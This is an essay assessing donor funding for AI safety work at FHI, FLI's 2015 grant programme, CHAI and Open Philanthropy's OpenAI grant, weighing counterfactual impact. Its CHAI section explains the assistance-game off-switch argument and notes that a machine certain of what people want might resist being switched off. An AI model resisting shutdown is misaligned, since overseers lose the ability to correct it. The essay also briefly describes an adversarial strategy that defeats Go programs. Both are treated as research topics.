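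Staff said at the time that they would have spent unrestricted money differently. In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an online appeal from when FHI had seven full-time researchers, one of them wrote that donations would stop people "slavishly following the requirements of the grants". He expected this to lead to more work on AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Beckstead that FHI had found four excellent applicants for one position and could afford only one. A researcher cost at most £77,000 a year, so hiring the other three would have cost about £230,000 a year.

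People seeking donations have every reason to stress what they lack. The loss was also smaller than it sounds, because FHI hired one of the three a year later and another soon joined a different project that Ó hÉigeartaigh thought valuable. Still, the list of papers supports the general complaint. FHI spent much of its early effort on enhancement and insurance, while its director was free to write the book that made the institute well known.

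### Later results and who paid for them

FHI's most successful offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was funded by later donations. It began in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a program on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should handle powerful AI. The program became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became independent. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, its 2017 grant of £1.6 million helped pay for part of the program. The early donors contributed by keeping FHI going until the program began.

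Open Philanthropy's money also paid for the Research Scholars Programme, which from 2018 gave young researchers two years to find their own subject. Two of its scholars worked with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, on a test of whether language models tell the truth. Major developers still use the test, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history published by a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds. Ough also mentions Jan Leike, who helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. FHI deserves only a little of the credit for that, because Leike did the work after leaving the institute. It is also unclear whether the method has done more good than harm, since it makes models both better behaved and more useful commercially.

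The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge would probably have existed without FHI's help. Tallinn, who gave £60,000 to start it, founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. But all three had other full-time jobs, and in April 2014 the centre had not yet begun its research programs. FHI lent it Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became its first executive director, and without him the centre would very likely have started more slowly.

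FHI's influence on policy is harder to assess. Its staff spoke to the British parliament and co-wrote a 2021 report on how well Britain could withstand extreme risks. That year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, at the United Nations. These are signs that politicians paid attention, but they don't show that policy changed. The researcher who answered questions under the earlier appeal wrote that officials and soldiers would "nod wisely and ask pertinent questions", but that FHI was not sure how much policy had changed as a result.

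Some of FHI's ideas apply directly to giving. Bostrom and two colleagues described the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a harmful step alone. Suppose ten donors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Having more donors makes both good and bad projects more likely to be funded.

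AI governance would surely have become a field by now without FHI, since governments began to worry about AI once ChatGPT had made it famous. But FHI gave the field a head start and trained some of its first researchers. Carrick Flynn, who worked on the governance program, wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's report that dozens of organizations now carry on FHI's mission, but that it had once been "mostly alone". Sandberg makes a smaller claim, writing that in many areas FHI's associates elsewhere did most of the work of building the field, while FHI gave them a stable place to meet. The Singularity Institute also worked on AI risk, though it had no university behind it.

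### The critics

Some critics think FHI spread harmful ideas. Bostrom's early papers helped to inspire longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, charges that eugenics lies behind it. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Torres had found an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email with an apology, calling the email disgusting and repudiating it. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and others took the email and the apology as support for the charge, and some of FHI's own staff disliked the apology.

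Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

That finding concerns Bostrom's character and leaves open whether FHI's ideas did harm. The email is also poor evidence on that question, because he wrote it nine years before FHI existed. Critics can find better evidence in FHI's publications, including its early research on human enhancement and a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. But by then FHI had largely turned away from enhancement because it thought AI and other catastrophic risks were more important. Longtermism also owes much to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome, who came to it by other routes. The charge therefore fits FHI's early interests better than it fits the AI work that later donors funded.

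Another worry is that *Superintelligence* encouraged people to build the technology it warned about. Altman and Musk both admired the book, and the next year they helped found OpenAI. This does not show that the book led them to do it, but a donor who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous cannot count the book's success in Silicon Valley as a pure gain.

In a personal reflection after the closure, Sandberg wrote that FHI may have developed a shared picture of the future that needed more constant challenge. One dissenter inside the institute was Eric Drexler, a senior researcher, who argued in 2019 that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from separate AI services, with little need for a single agent pursuing goals. Karnofsky had made a similar case for AI tools in his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute.

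### Did the early money do more per pound?

At first sight, the early donors got much better value. With about £4.4 million, FHI helped to create an academic field and produced *Superintelligence*. It was then offered three times as much, and closed six years later.

But £13.3 million was the maximum. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, or between £9 million and £10 million, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant went unspent, but he gives no figure. If FHI spent half of what Open Philanthropy committed, it spent about £4.7 million, hardly more than the early total. Open Philanthropy could also still use any money it hadn't paid out for something else.

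The early total is too low because it omits the public research grants, and the later one omits Open Philanthropy's other gifts. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling about $20.4 million, including $3.1 million in 2021 for research scholars. Nobody has published the figures needed for a proper comparison, especially how much FHI spent each year and on what.

The university also made the later money harder to use, a problem that had little to do with when Open Philanthropy gave it. In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and by June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Flynn once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic a donor offered to pay for FHI to extend its Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, but the university's procedures made the gift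 too hard to accept, and the expansion never happened.

Flynn blames Oxford for FHI's closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI from 2011, puts more of the blame on Bostrom's handling of the faculty. He recalls that FHI was constantly uncooperative and that this hurt it badly. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the scholars program, resigned with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has said little in public, so almost all the evidence comes from FHI's side. But Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, survived, which makes it hard to blame the faculty's rules alone.

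Growth probably made the trouble worse. FHI reached about 40 staff and became larger than the faculty that housed it, and Sandberg admits that it did not adapt its informal structure well. Open Philanthropy had warned of a related problem in 2017, before the freeze, when it said that the impact of more money "may scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget might produce much less than double the results. Bostrom was responsible for much of FHI's best work, his own research already had funding, and he gave junior researchers little guidance. This was a good reason to expect less from each extra pound, though the freeze made it impossible to tell how much less.

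The conditions attached to a gift seem to have mattered at least as much as its date. Amlin's £900,000 came early and did little for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's £1.6 million came as general support eleven years after FHI opened, and helped to start FHI's most successful offshoot. FHI put £1 million of it into reserves, which let it promise people jobs before the next grant arrived. Sandberg also concludes that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than large sums. These two cases support him, though grantees nearly always say this.

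The early donors' advantage also depends heavily on one book, *Superintelligence*. Without it, the first decade would have produced a conference, an edited volume, a share in a blog and many papers, some of them on insurance. The later years, with the governance center and the scholars, might then look better, and many of those scholars are still early in their careers. Martin gave his money in 2005, four years before Bostrom started the book, and Bostrom at first planned only one chapter on AI.

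## Grants to university researchers: the 2015 Future of Life Institute programme and CHAI

In January 2015, six months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, FLI issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Musk said he promised $10 million because of those signatures (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

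MIRI and FHI employed people who had already decided to work on the long-term future. FLI also wanted to reach mainstream academics, and many of its applicants already had a university salary and a research program. The value of a grant to one of these applicants depended on whether it changed what they worked on.

### How FLI chose 37 projects

Applicants had until March 1 to submit a short proposal. Future of Life Institute (2015) counted about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by May 17. Under the rules in the institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially and a panel then ranked them. Universities could keep no more than 15% of a grant for overheads.

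On July 1, FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. It planned to give them about $7 million, including Open Philanthropy's top-up, though Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the sum awarded at $6.5 million. More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, was for a policy center that Oxford and Cambridge would run under Bostrom. The smallest grant was $20,000. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* also mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

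Open Philanthropy influenced which projects were chosen and paid for some of them. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that would probably otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten went through and four won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's review of the program after 18 months.

Open Philanthropy's grant also helped FLI work around a condition of Musk's donation. Musk required FLI to spend his $6 million evenly, on $2 million of projects a year for three years. A one-year project would use part of the first year's $2 million and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years, so FLI could hardly spend the whole sum unless every project ran for three years. Open Philanthropy funded some of the shorter projects, and its staff helped spread the budgets of others over a longer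 period.

The grants were small by the standards of computer science. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets contributed to these withdrawals, and that the withdrawals helped explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which nearly all of today's leading AI systems rely on. Researchers with plenty of other funding had little reason to take up a new subject for so little money, so the program was least successful at attracting some of the people it most needed.

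### What the grantees did next

Paul Christiano won a grant to study machines that make the choices a human operator would have made if involved. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and that year was first author of the paper that established reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to train neural networks. Amodei and Jan Leike were among his co-authors. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

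Long Ouyang's project studied software that writes programs from a user's examples. According to the project summary in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, such software was "truthful rather than helpful" because it met the literal request but missed the intention behind it. In 2022 Ouyang was the first author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that was trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

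Other grantees moved further from safety. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, left in 2018 to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on guarantees for reasoning under uncertainty. He later co-wrote a 2023 paper on direct preference optimization, a simpler way of training models on people's preferences, and co-founded Inception, which sells language models.

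These careers are weak evidence that the grants were valuable. Christiano had been writing about the control of AI before he applied, and OpenAI would surely have wanted to hire him without the grant. Nothing suggests that Ermon's grant led to his later work on preferences, which had a different subject. Judging the program by its prominent grantees also overrates it, because a competition that picks able people will have successful alumni even if its money changes nothing.

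The effect is easier to see for people without a university post. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a small project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace 2015), she announced $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI, enough together to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016, she and several colleagues, including Owain Evans, another FLI grantee, surveyed machine-learning researchers about when AI would outperform humans. Without the money, AI Impacts might have had no paid staff.

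### Open Philanthropy's verdict on the program

The 18-month review is the closest thing to a retrospective on the FLI grants. Daniel Dewey, who had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they were unlikely to have happened without the programme.

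He was less impressed by the rest. He thought that some of the six projects on policy and strategy would probably have gone ahead anyway, and that Open Philanthropy would not have wanted to fund them. Another eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He thought they too would have been fairly likely to do similar work without FLI.

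Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because nobody had examined the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. These ties would be more likely to make him overstate the program's effect than understate it, yet he could name only nine of the 37 projects as both promising and dependent on the money.

Grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures show activity, but they include work the grantees might have done anyway under a different label. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers could describe a proposal as safety research and then carry on with their existing work, without trying to solve any open problem in controlling AI.

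The review also covered Open Philanthropy's own contribution of $1,186,000. About eight projects had been below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of them had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought it was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time. Open Philanthropy claimed credit for only a small part of the program's wider benefits, because Musk was already paying for a program.

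Some of those benefits may have been greater than the value of the research. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. The NSF official had approached him partly because of the open letter, so the letter, which cost almost nothing, is a likelier cause than the grants. Nobody appears to have published a full retrospective since, although the last of the three-year projects should have ended around 2018.

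### Why Open Philanthropy backed Russell

Russell received $342,727 of the FLI money for teaching AI systems to infer what people want, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave him 16 times as much to start CHAI.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would give people who already cared about the subject more time to work on it. It also thought that a well-funded center at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. Its staff had studied how philanthropists build new academic fields and found that those who succeeded very often funded centers like this. The staff also knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the dangers of advanced AI.

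### A machine that is unsure what people want

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fix in advance. Russell thinks this is dangerous because designers will leave out something that matters, and a capable machine will pursue the faulty objective anyway. In *Progress Report* (Russell 2020), he gives the example of social media systems that choose what people see to maximize "engagement", and he blames these systems for pushing people towards extremes.

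He proposes a machine whose only aim is to help people get what they prefer. It starts out unsure what that is, and treats what people do as evidence. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. It expects a coffee lover to make coffee on 90% of mornings and a tea lover to do so on 20%. If it sees the owner make coffee one morning, the chance that she prefers coffee rises to

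(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

CHAI's researchers call this an *assistance game*, in which the human and the machine work towards the same goal but only the human knows what it is.

Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If it first lets the owner decide, and she always permits a good plan and stops a bad one, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 units.

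The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she is wrong 40% of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 units, no better than going ahead. In this example the robot should defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

Russell admits that this does not fully solve the problem. A machine that started with the wrong assumptions might become certain it knew what people wanted, and then resist being switched off. Preferences are also hard to infer from behavior. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann showed that it is impossible to tell from behavior alone what people want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played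 well. A machine needs some assumptions about human error to tell the difference, and Evans had won his FLI grant to work on this problem.

### How much of today's practice came from CHAI

Companies' current methods for training models take very little directly from assistance games. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This shares CHAI's premise that a machine should learn its aims from people. But once the scoring model is finished, the main model pursues a high score, much like the machines with fixed objectives that Russell warns about. It does not stay uncertain and keep learning from its user in the way an assistance game requires.

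The method also has other origins. Christiano and his co-authors developed it for neural networks at OpenAI and DeepMind, building on years of academic work on learning from human judgments. Russell had contributed to that older research in 2000, 16 years before CHAI opened, when he and Andrew Ng published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Companies also did most of the work on newer methods, such as training models to follow written principles or to solve problems whose answers a computer can check.

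Russell reports that CHAI's researchers have shown how methods from many other groups fit into the framework of assistance games. This may help people understand those methods, but it does not mean that anyone derived them from the framework. CHAI has probably influenced companies more through its people. Anca Dragan, one of its founding investigators, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where a former CHAI student, Rohin Shah, also works on safety.

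The case for CHAI's work on the weaknesses of AI systems is simpler. Its researchers helped find a strategy that beats Go programs far stronger than any human player. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, calls the strategy silly and says no human would fall for it. The result showed that a system can do very well in ordinary tests and still fail badly against an opponent looking for its flaws.

### Students and alumni

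By 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five. Its yearly workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work.

In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counts 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021 and six students who finished their PhDs and found jobs, although the details he gives indicate that one of the six was a postdoc. In the year to April 2023, CHAI's students published 32 papers and another four completed their PhDs. Of these ten people, six took university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Cornell Tech, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Two went to DeepMind, one to the self-driving car company Cruise and one to FAR AI, a new safety research organization.

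Russell's reports also describe alumni who owed less to CHAI. Dorsa Sadigh, now a professor at Stanford, comes first in the 2020 list, but she came from another Berkeley professor's lab and got her PhD in 2017, a year after CHAI opened. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, became interested through a course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before Open Philanthropy's grant. Shah is a better example of what the center could do. He had studied programming languages and switched to AI safety when he joined CHAI in 2017. He then started a weekly newsletter on alignment research, and within three years he and his team had summarized almost 1,500 papers.

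Claims about policy need similar care. In 2023 Russell reported that his involvement had been "instrumental" in making recommender systems, which choose what people see online, a high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act. But legislators left the provision out of the final law.

### What money adds for people who already have jobs

Russell has taught at Berkeley since 1986, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*. He did not need a donor to pay his salary, and he was working on the control of AI before CHAI existed. The first paper on assistance games, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, appeared in June 2016, two months before the grant. Without the grant, Russell would very likely still have written *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, and published the 2020 edition of his textbook. A donor can't claim much credit for CHAI's central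 idea or for Russell's decision to promote it.

Students and postdocs do most of the research in a computer science department, and they tend to work on whatever their professor can find money for. The $5,555,550 grant to CHAI came to about $1.1 million a year. Even at $60,000 per student, which is less than the real cost, that would have supported at most 18 students if CHAI had spent it on nothing else. CHAI had about 25 PhD students, so it must have had other funding, such as fellowships and its investigators' other grants. Most of these students would probably have done PhDs in AI anyway, so the grant mainly changed the subject they worked on and the people around them.

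This effect can still be large. Berkeley's admissions committee, which includes several of CHAI's investigators, noticed that more and more applicants mentioned the center. Six new PhD students joined in autumn 2020, a record. Hadfield-Menell, who was already Russell's student when CHAI opened, later became a professor at MIT. Russell believes Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university hired after a job talk focused on the dangers of misaligned AI. A few such appointments can lead to more, since each new professor trains students.

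Later grants show what else CHAI was short of. Open Philanthropy gave several through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. One grant of $705,000 partly paid for machine-learning researchers whom the nonprofit hired itself. Open Philanthropy later gave $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and someone to run it part-time, and $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. A professor's salary covers none of this. An outside nonprofit can also often hire people and buy equipment faster than a university can, and FHI's trouble with Oxford shows how valuable that may be.

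Some other donor might eventually have paid for CHAI. Russell had applied to the NSF, and he won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences in 2022. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop that same year, six years after it opened. These late dates support Open Philanthropy's belief in 2016 that nobody else was about to provide the money. Without its grant, Russell would probably have had a smaller group for several years, and most of the students who joined in that time would have gone elsewhere.

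### The renewal and outside opinions

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a $200,000 supplement for students and postdocs. The main renewal, in January 2021, was $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is more than twice the yearly rate of the first grant. Including the three grants through the nonprofit, Open Philanthropy has given CHAI at least $20 million.

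Open Philanthropy's short explanation for the renewal said that the money would let CHAI expand its research and its training of students, but did not assess what the first grant had achieved. A funder rarely doubles its support for a project that has disappointed it, so the renewal is some evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied. But this is the funder's opinion of its own grant, and a donor that helped create a center also has other reasons not to let it shrink.

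Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast offers a slightly better test. CHAI planned to spend about $3 million in 2019, so it probably reached the forecast's $2 million a year at about the right time. The forecast also predicted that CHAI would earn a good reputation, but that depends on the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who have not made them public.

No outsider seems to have fully evaluated CHAI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, included it among four organizations it recommended for protecting the long-term future. A pseudonymous writer who compares AI safety charities every year read CHAI's 2018 papers and found much of the work interesting. He called Shah's newsletter excellent and admired several papers on learning what people want, though he thought some of CHAI's other topics were less relevant to catastrophic risk. He set out to compare each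 group's output with its budget, which no funder had done in public, but he relied on only a year's papers and did not count teaching or public outreach.

He also estimated that CHAI had about two years' expenses in reserve, counting grants that donors had promised but not yet paid. A small donation at the end of 2018 was therefore unlikely to change much at CHAI in the short run.

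## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, seven months after it paid to start CHAI, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, more than five times what it had given CHAI. Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old. Unlike Russell, who studied the dangers of advanced AI, it was trying to build it, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. People in AI safety still disagree about whether this was one of Open Philanthropy's best grants or one of its worst.

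### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. It wanted to be closely involved with a laboratory that did leading research and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

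Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky would visit OpenAI about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to press for alignment research and serious study of the policy problems AI might cause. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety a respectable career inside AI companies.

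The size of the grant depended on Open Philanthropy's view that, if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred gaining a place inside an important organization to funding any single line of research. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six years after the grant, so Open Philanthropy was right about which organization would matter.

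Open Philanthropy never discussed in its published case for the grant whether the money might speed up AI development. It said it could not easily explain its full thinking, so its staff may have considered this in private. It also wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership, so its view in 2017 was not quite that of some defenders who now treat the money as merely the price of a board seat.

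The two organizations had also disagreed about strategy. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs had to be kept secure. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

### Close ties and a missing review

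Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. It also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. The ties are more worrying for Open Philanthropy's decision to trust OpenAI's leaders and its expectation that it could influence them.

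Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

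Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published such a review. A user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, looked for one and found neither a review nor any later grant to OpenAI. The user concluded that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed. The lack of a later grant does not show this, because by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and had little need for $10 million a year from a charity. Still, Open Philanthropy did publish a review of its grant to FLI, which was about one twenty-fifth the size.

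### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

The most detailed defense of the grant is on the EA Forum, where it now appears under an anonymous account. A mirror of the Forum shows the same text under the name of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder. Other details fit him too. The author had discussed the grant with Karnofsky, sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and in other comments mentions Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, by her first name. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, paid the grant, so Moskovitz was defending his own spending.

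Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is plainly right, since OpenAI had started 15 months earlier. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its first donors might have given more. He was very skeptical that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped the grant had slowed it down.

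A critic replied that most people think OpenAI would still have existed without the grant, but would have had less money or accepted worse terms, and that either might have slowed it down.

The grant was large compared with OpenAI's budget. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that. The full $30 million was between a fifth and a quarter of all the donations OpenAI says its nonprofit received.

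One year of the grant would have covered more than half the first-year cost of a computing expansion that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wanted in July 2017. He hoped to expand the company's cluster from 600 specialized chips to 5,000, and estimated that this would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. His estimates appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released in court or by OpenAI.

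Another critic on the EA Forum compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. With about $135 million in donations, OpenAI's chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or 74%. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it would be 65%. But if OpenAI could have spent $1 billion, a breakthrough would have been practically certain with or without the grant.

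Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had watched Vicarious raise several rounds while it was only a research lab, and its investors had responded to a good story and modest progress. He thought OpenAI would only have needed to find another $30 million, which is much easier than impressing someone enough to invest $1 billion. He also pointed out that OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion.

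Those promises were a poor substitute for cash, since Musk gave only a small part of the $1 billion that OpenAI (2025) said he had pledged. In September 2017, six months after Open Philanthropy's grant, he told OpenAI's other leaders that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Sam Altman was certain then that OpenAI could raise tens of millions of dollars in donations, but unsure whether it could raise more.

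Investors were a better alternative. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had approached. By March, four or five large companies were interested in investing with a cap on their returns. This supports Moskovitz's main claim, since OpenAI could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's money within a year or so, though it would have had to give investors a stake.

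It is less clear that the grant delayed the for-profit arm. OpenAI's leaders were already discussing one in July 2017, four months after the grant. According to OpenAI, the talks failed that September because the other founders refused to give Musk control. That dispute probably caused more delay than the grant did.

Karnofsky may have tried to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI's other leaders, told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit". She said he had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and that Altman had mentioned $100 million. Zilis was repeating what Altman had told her, and Altman was telling Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit, which gave him a reason to make donations look plentiful. Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, and no such grant followed.

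Money for OpenAI could also have helped its rivals. Sutskever reported in 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run over obstacles. In early 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that publishing research might make things worse if OpenAI could not compete with Google, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

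The money alone probably sped up OpenAI by some months at most. OpenAI built its first GPT models, the ancestors of ChatGPT, during the three years of the grant, and because the grant was for general support, it could have paid for that work. But OpenAI soon needed far more than $30 million. By December 2018 Musk was telling its leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

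### Endorsement and recruitment

Some critics worry more about how the grant affected OpenAI's reputation. They say support from the field's largest funder helped OpenAI appear safer than it was and drew people who cared about safety into jobs where they made AI more capable.

Even one of the grant's strongest defenders saw this as its main risk. In a 2023 EA Forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, the defender wrote that the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best in terms of impact. They guessed that staff inspired by effective altruism had brought advanced AI closer by six months to three years, far more than the money had. But they thought that most of these staff would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, and that having them there had probably done more good than harm.

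Amodei and Christiano, the two best-known recruits, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it did not bring them there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company. Nobody seems to have counted the people who joined later because of the grant. A survey of early staff could help estimate that number, if they still remember why they took the job.

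Commenters also argued about how much acceleration would be worth accepting. One imagined that the grant had sped up the race by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called this an excellent trade. An opponent thought that a speed-up of 0.1% would probably outweigh the same benefit. If advanced AI were ten years away, a 0.001% speed-up would bring it less than an hour closer, and a 0.1% speed-up would bring it between three and four days closer. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the change in focus, so the example mostly shows what the two sides would need to know.

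In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years. One commenter thought this alone suggested that the grant had been worthwhile. Will Aldred replied that 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be a tiny share of what it had by 2027, because the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the share would be less than 0.1%. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work less than a year after making the promise.

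### What the board seat led to

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. During that time OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it. In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm with unusual safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could own shares, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

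Karnofsky had joined the board to encourage measures like these. But he was one of eight directors in 2019, and the public record does not show which measures he proposed or how hard he argued for them. Moskovitz wrote only that Karnofsky had raised safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. By Moskovitz's account, Altman had offered the seat casually and would not have minded a refusal. If so, Open Philanthropy might have got a similar role for less money.

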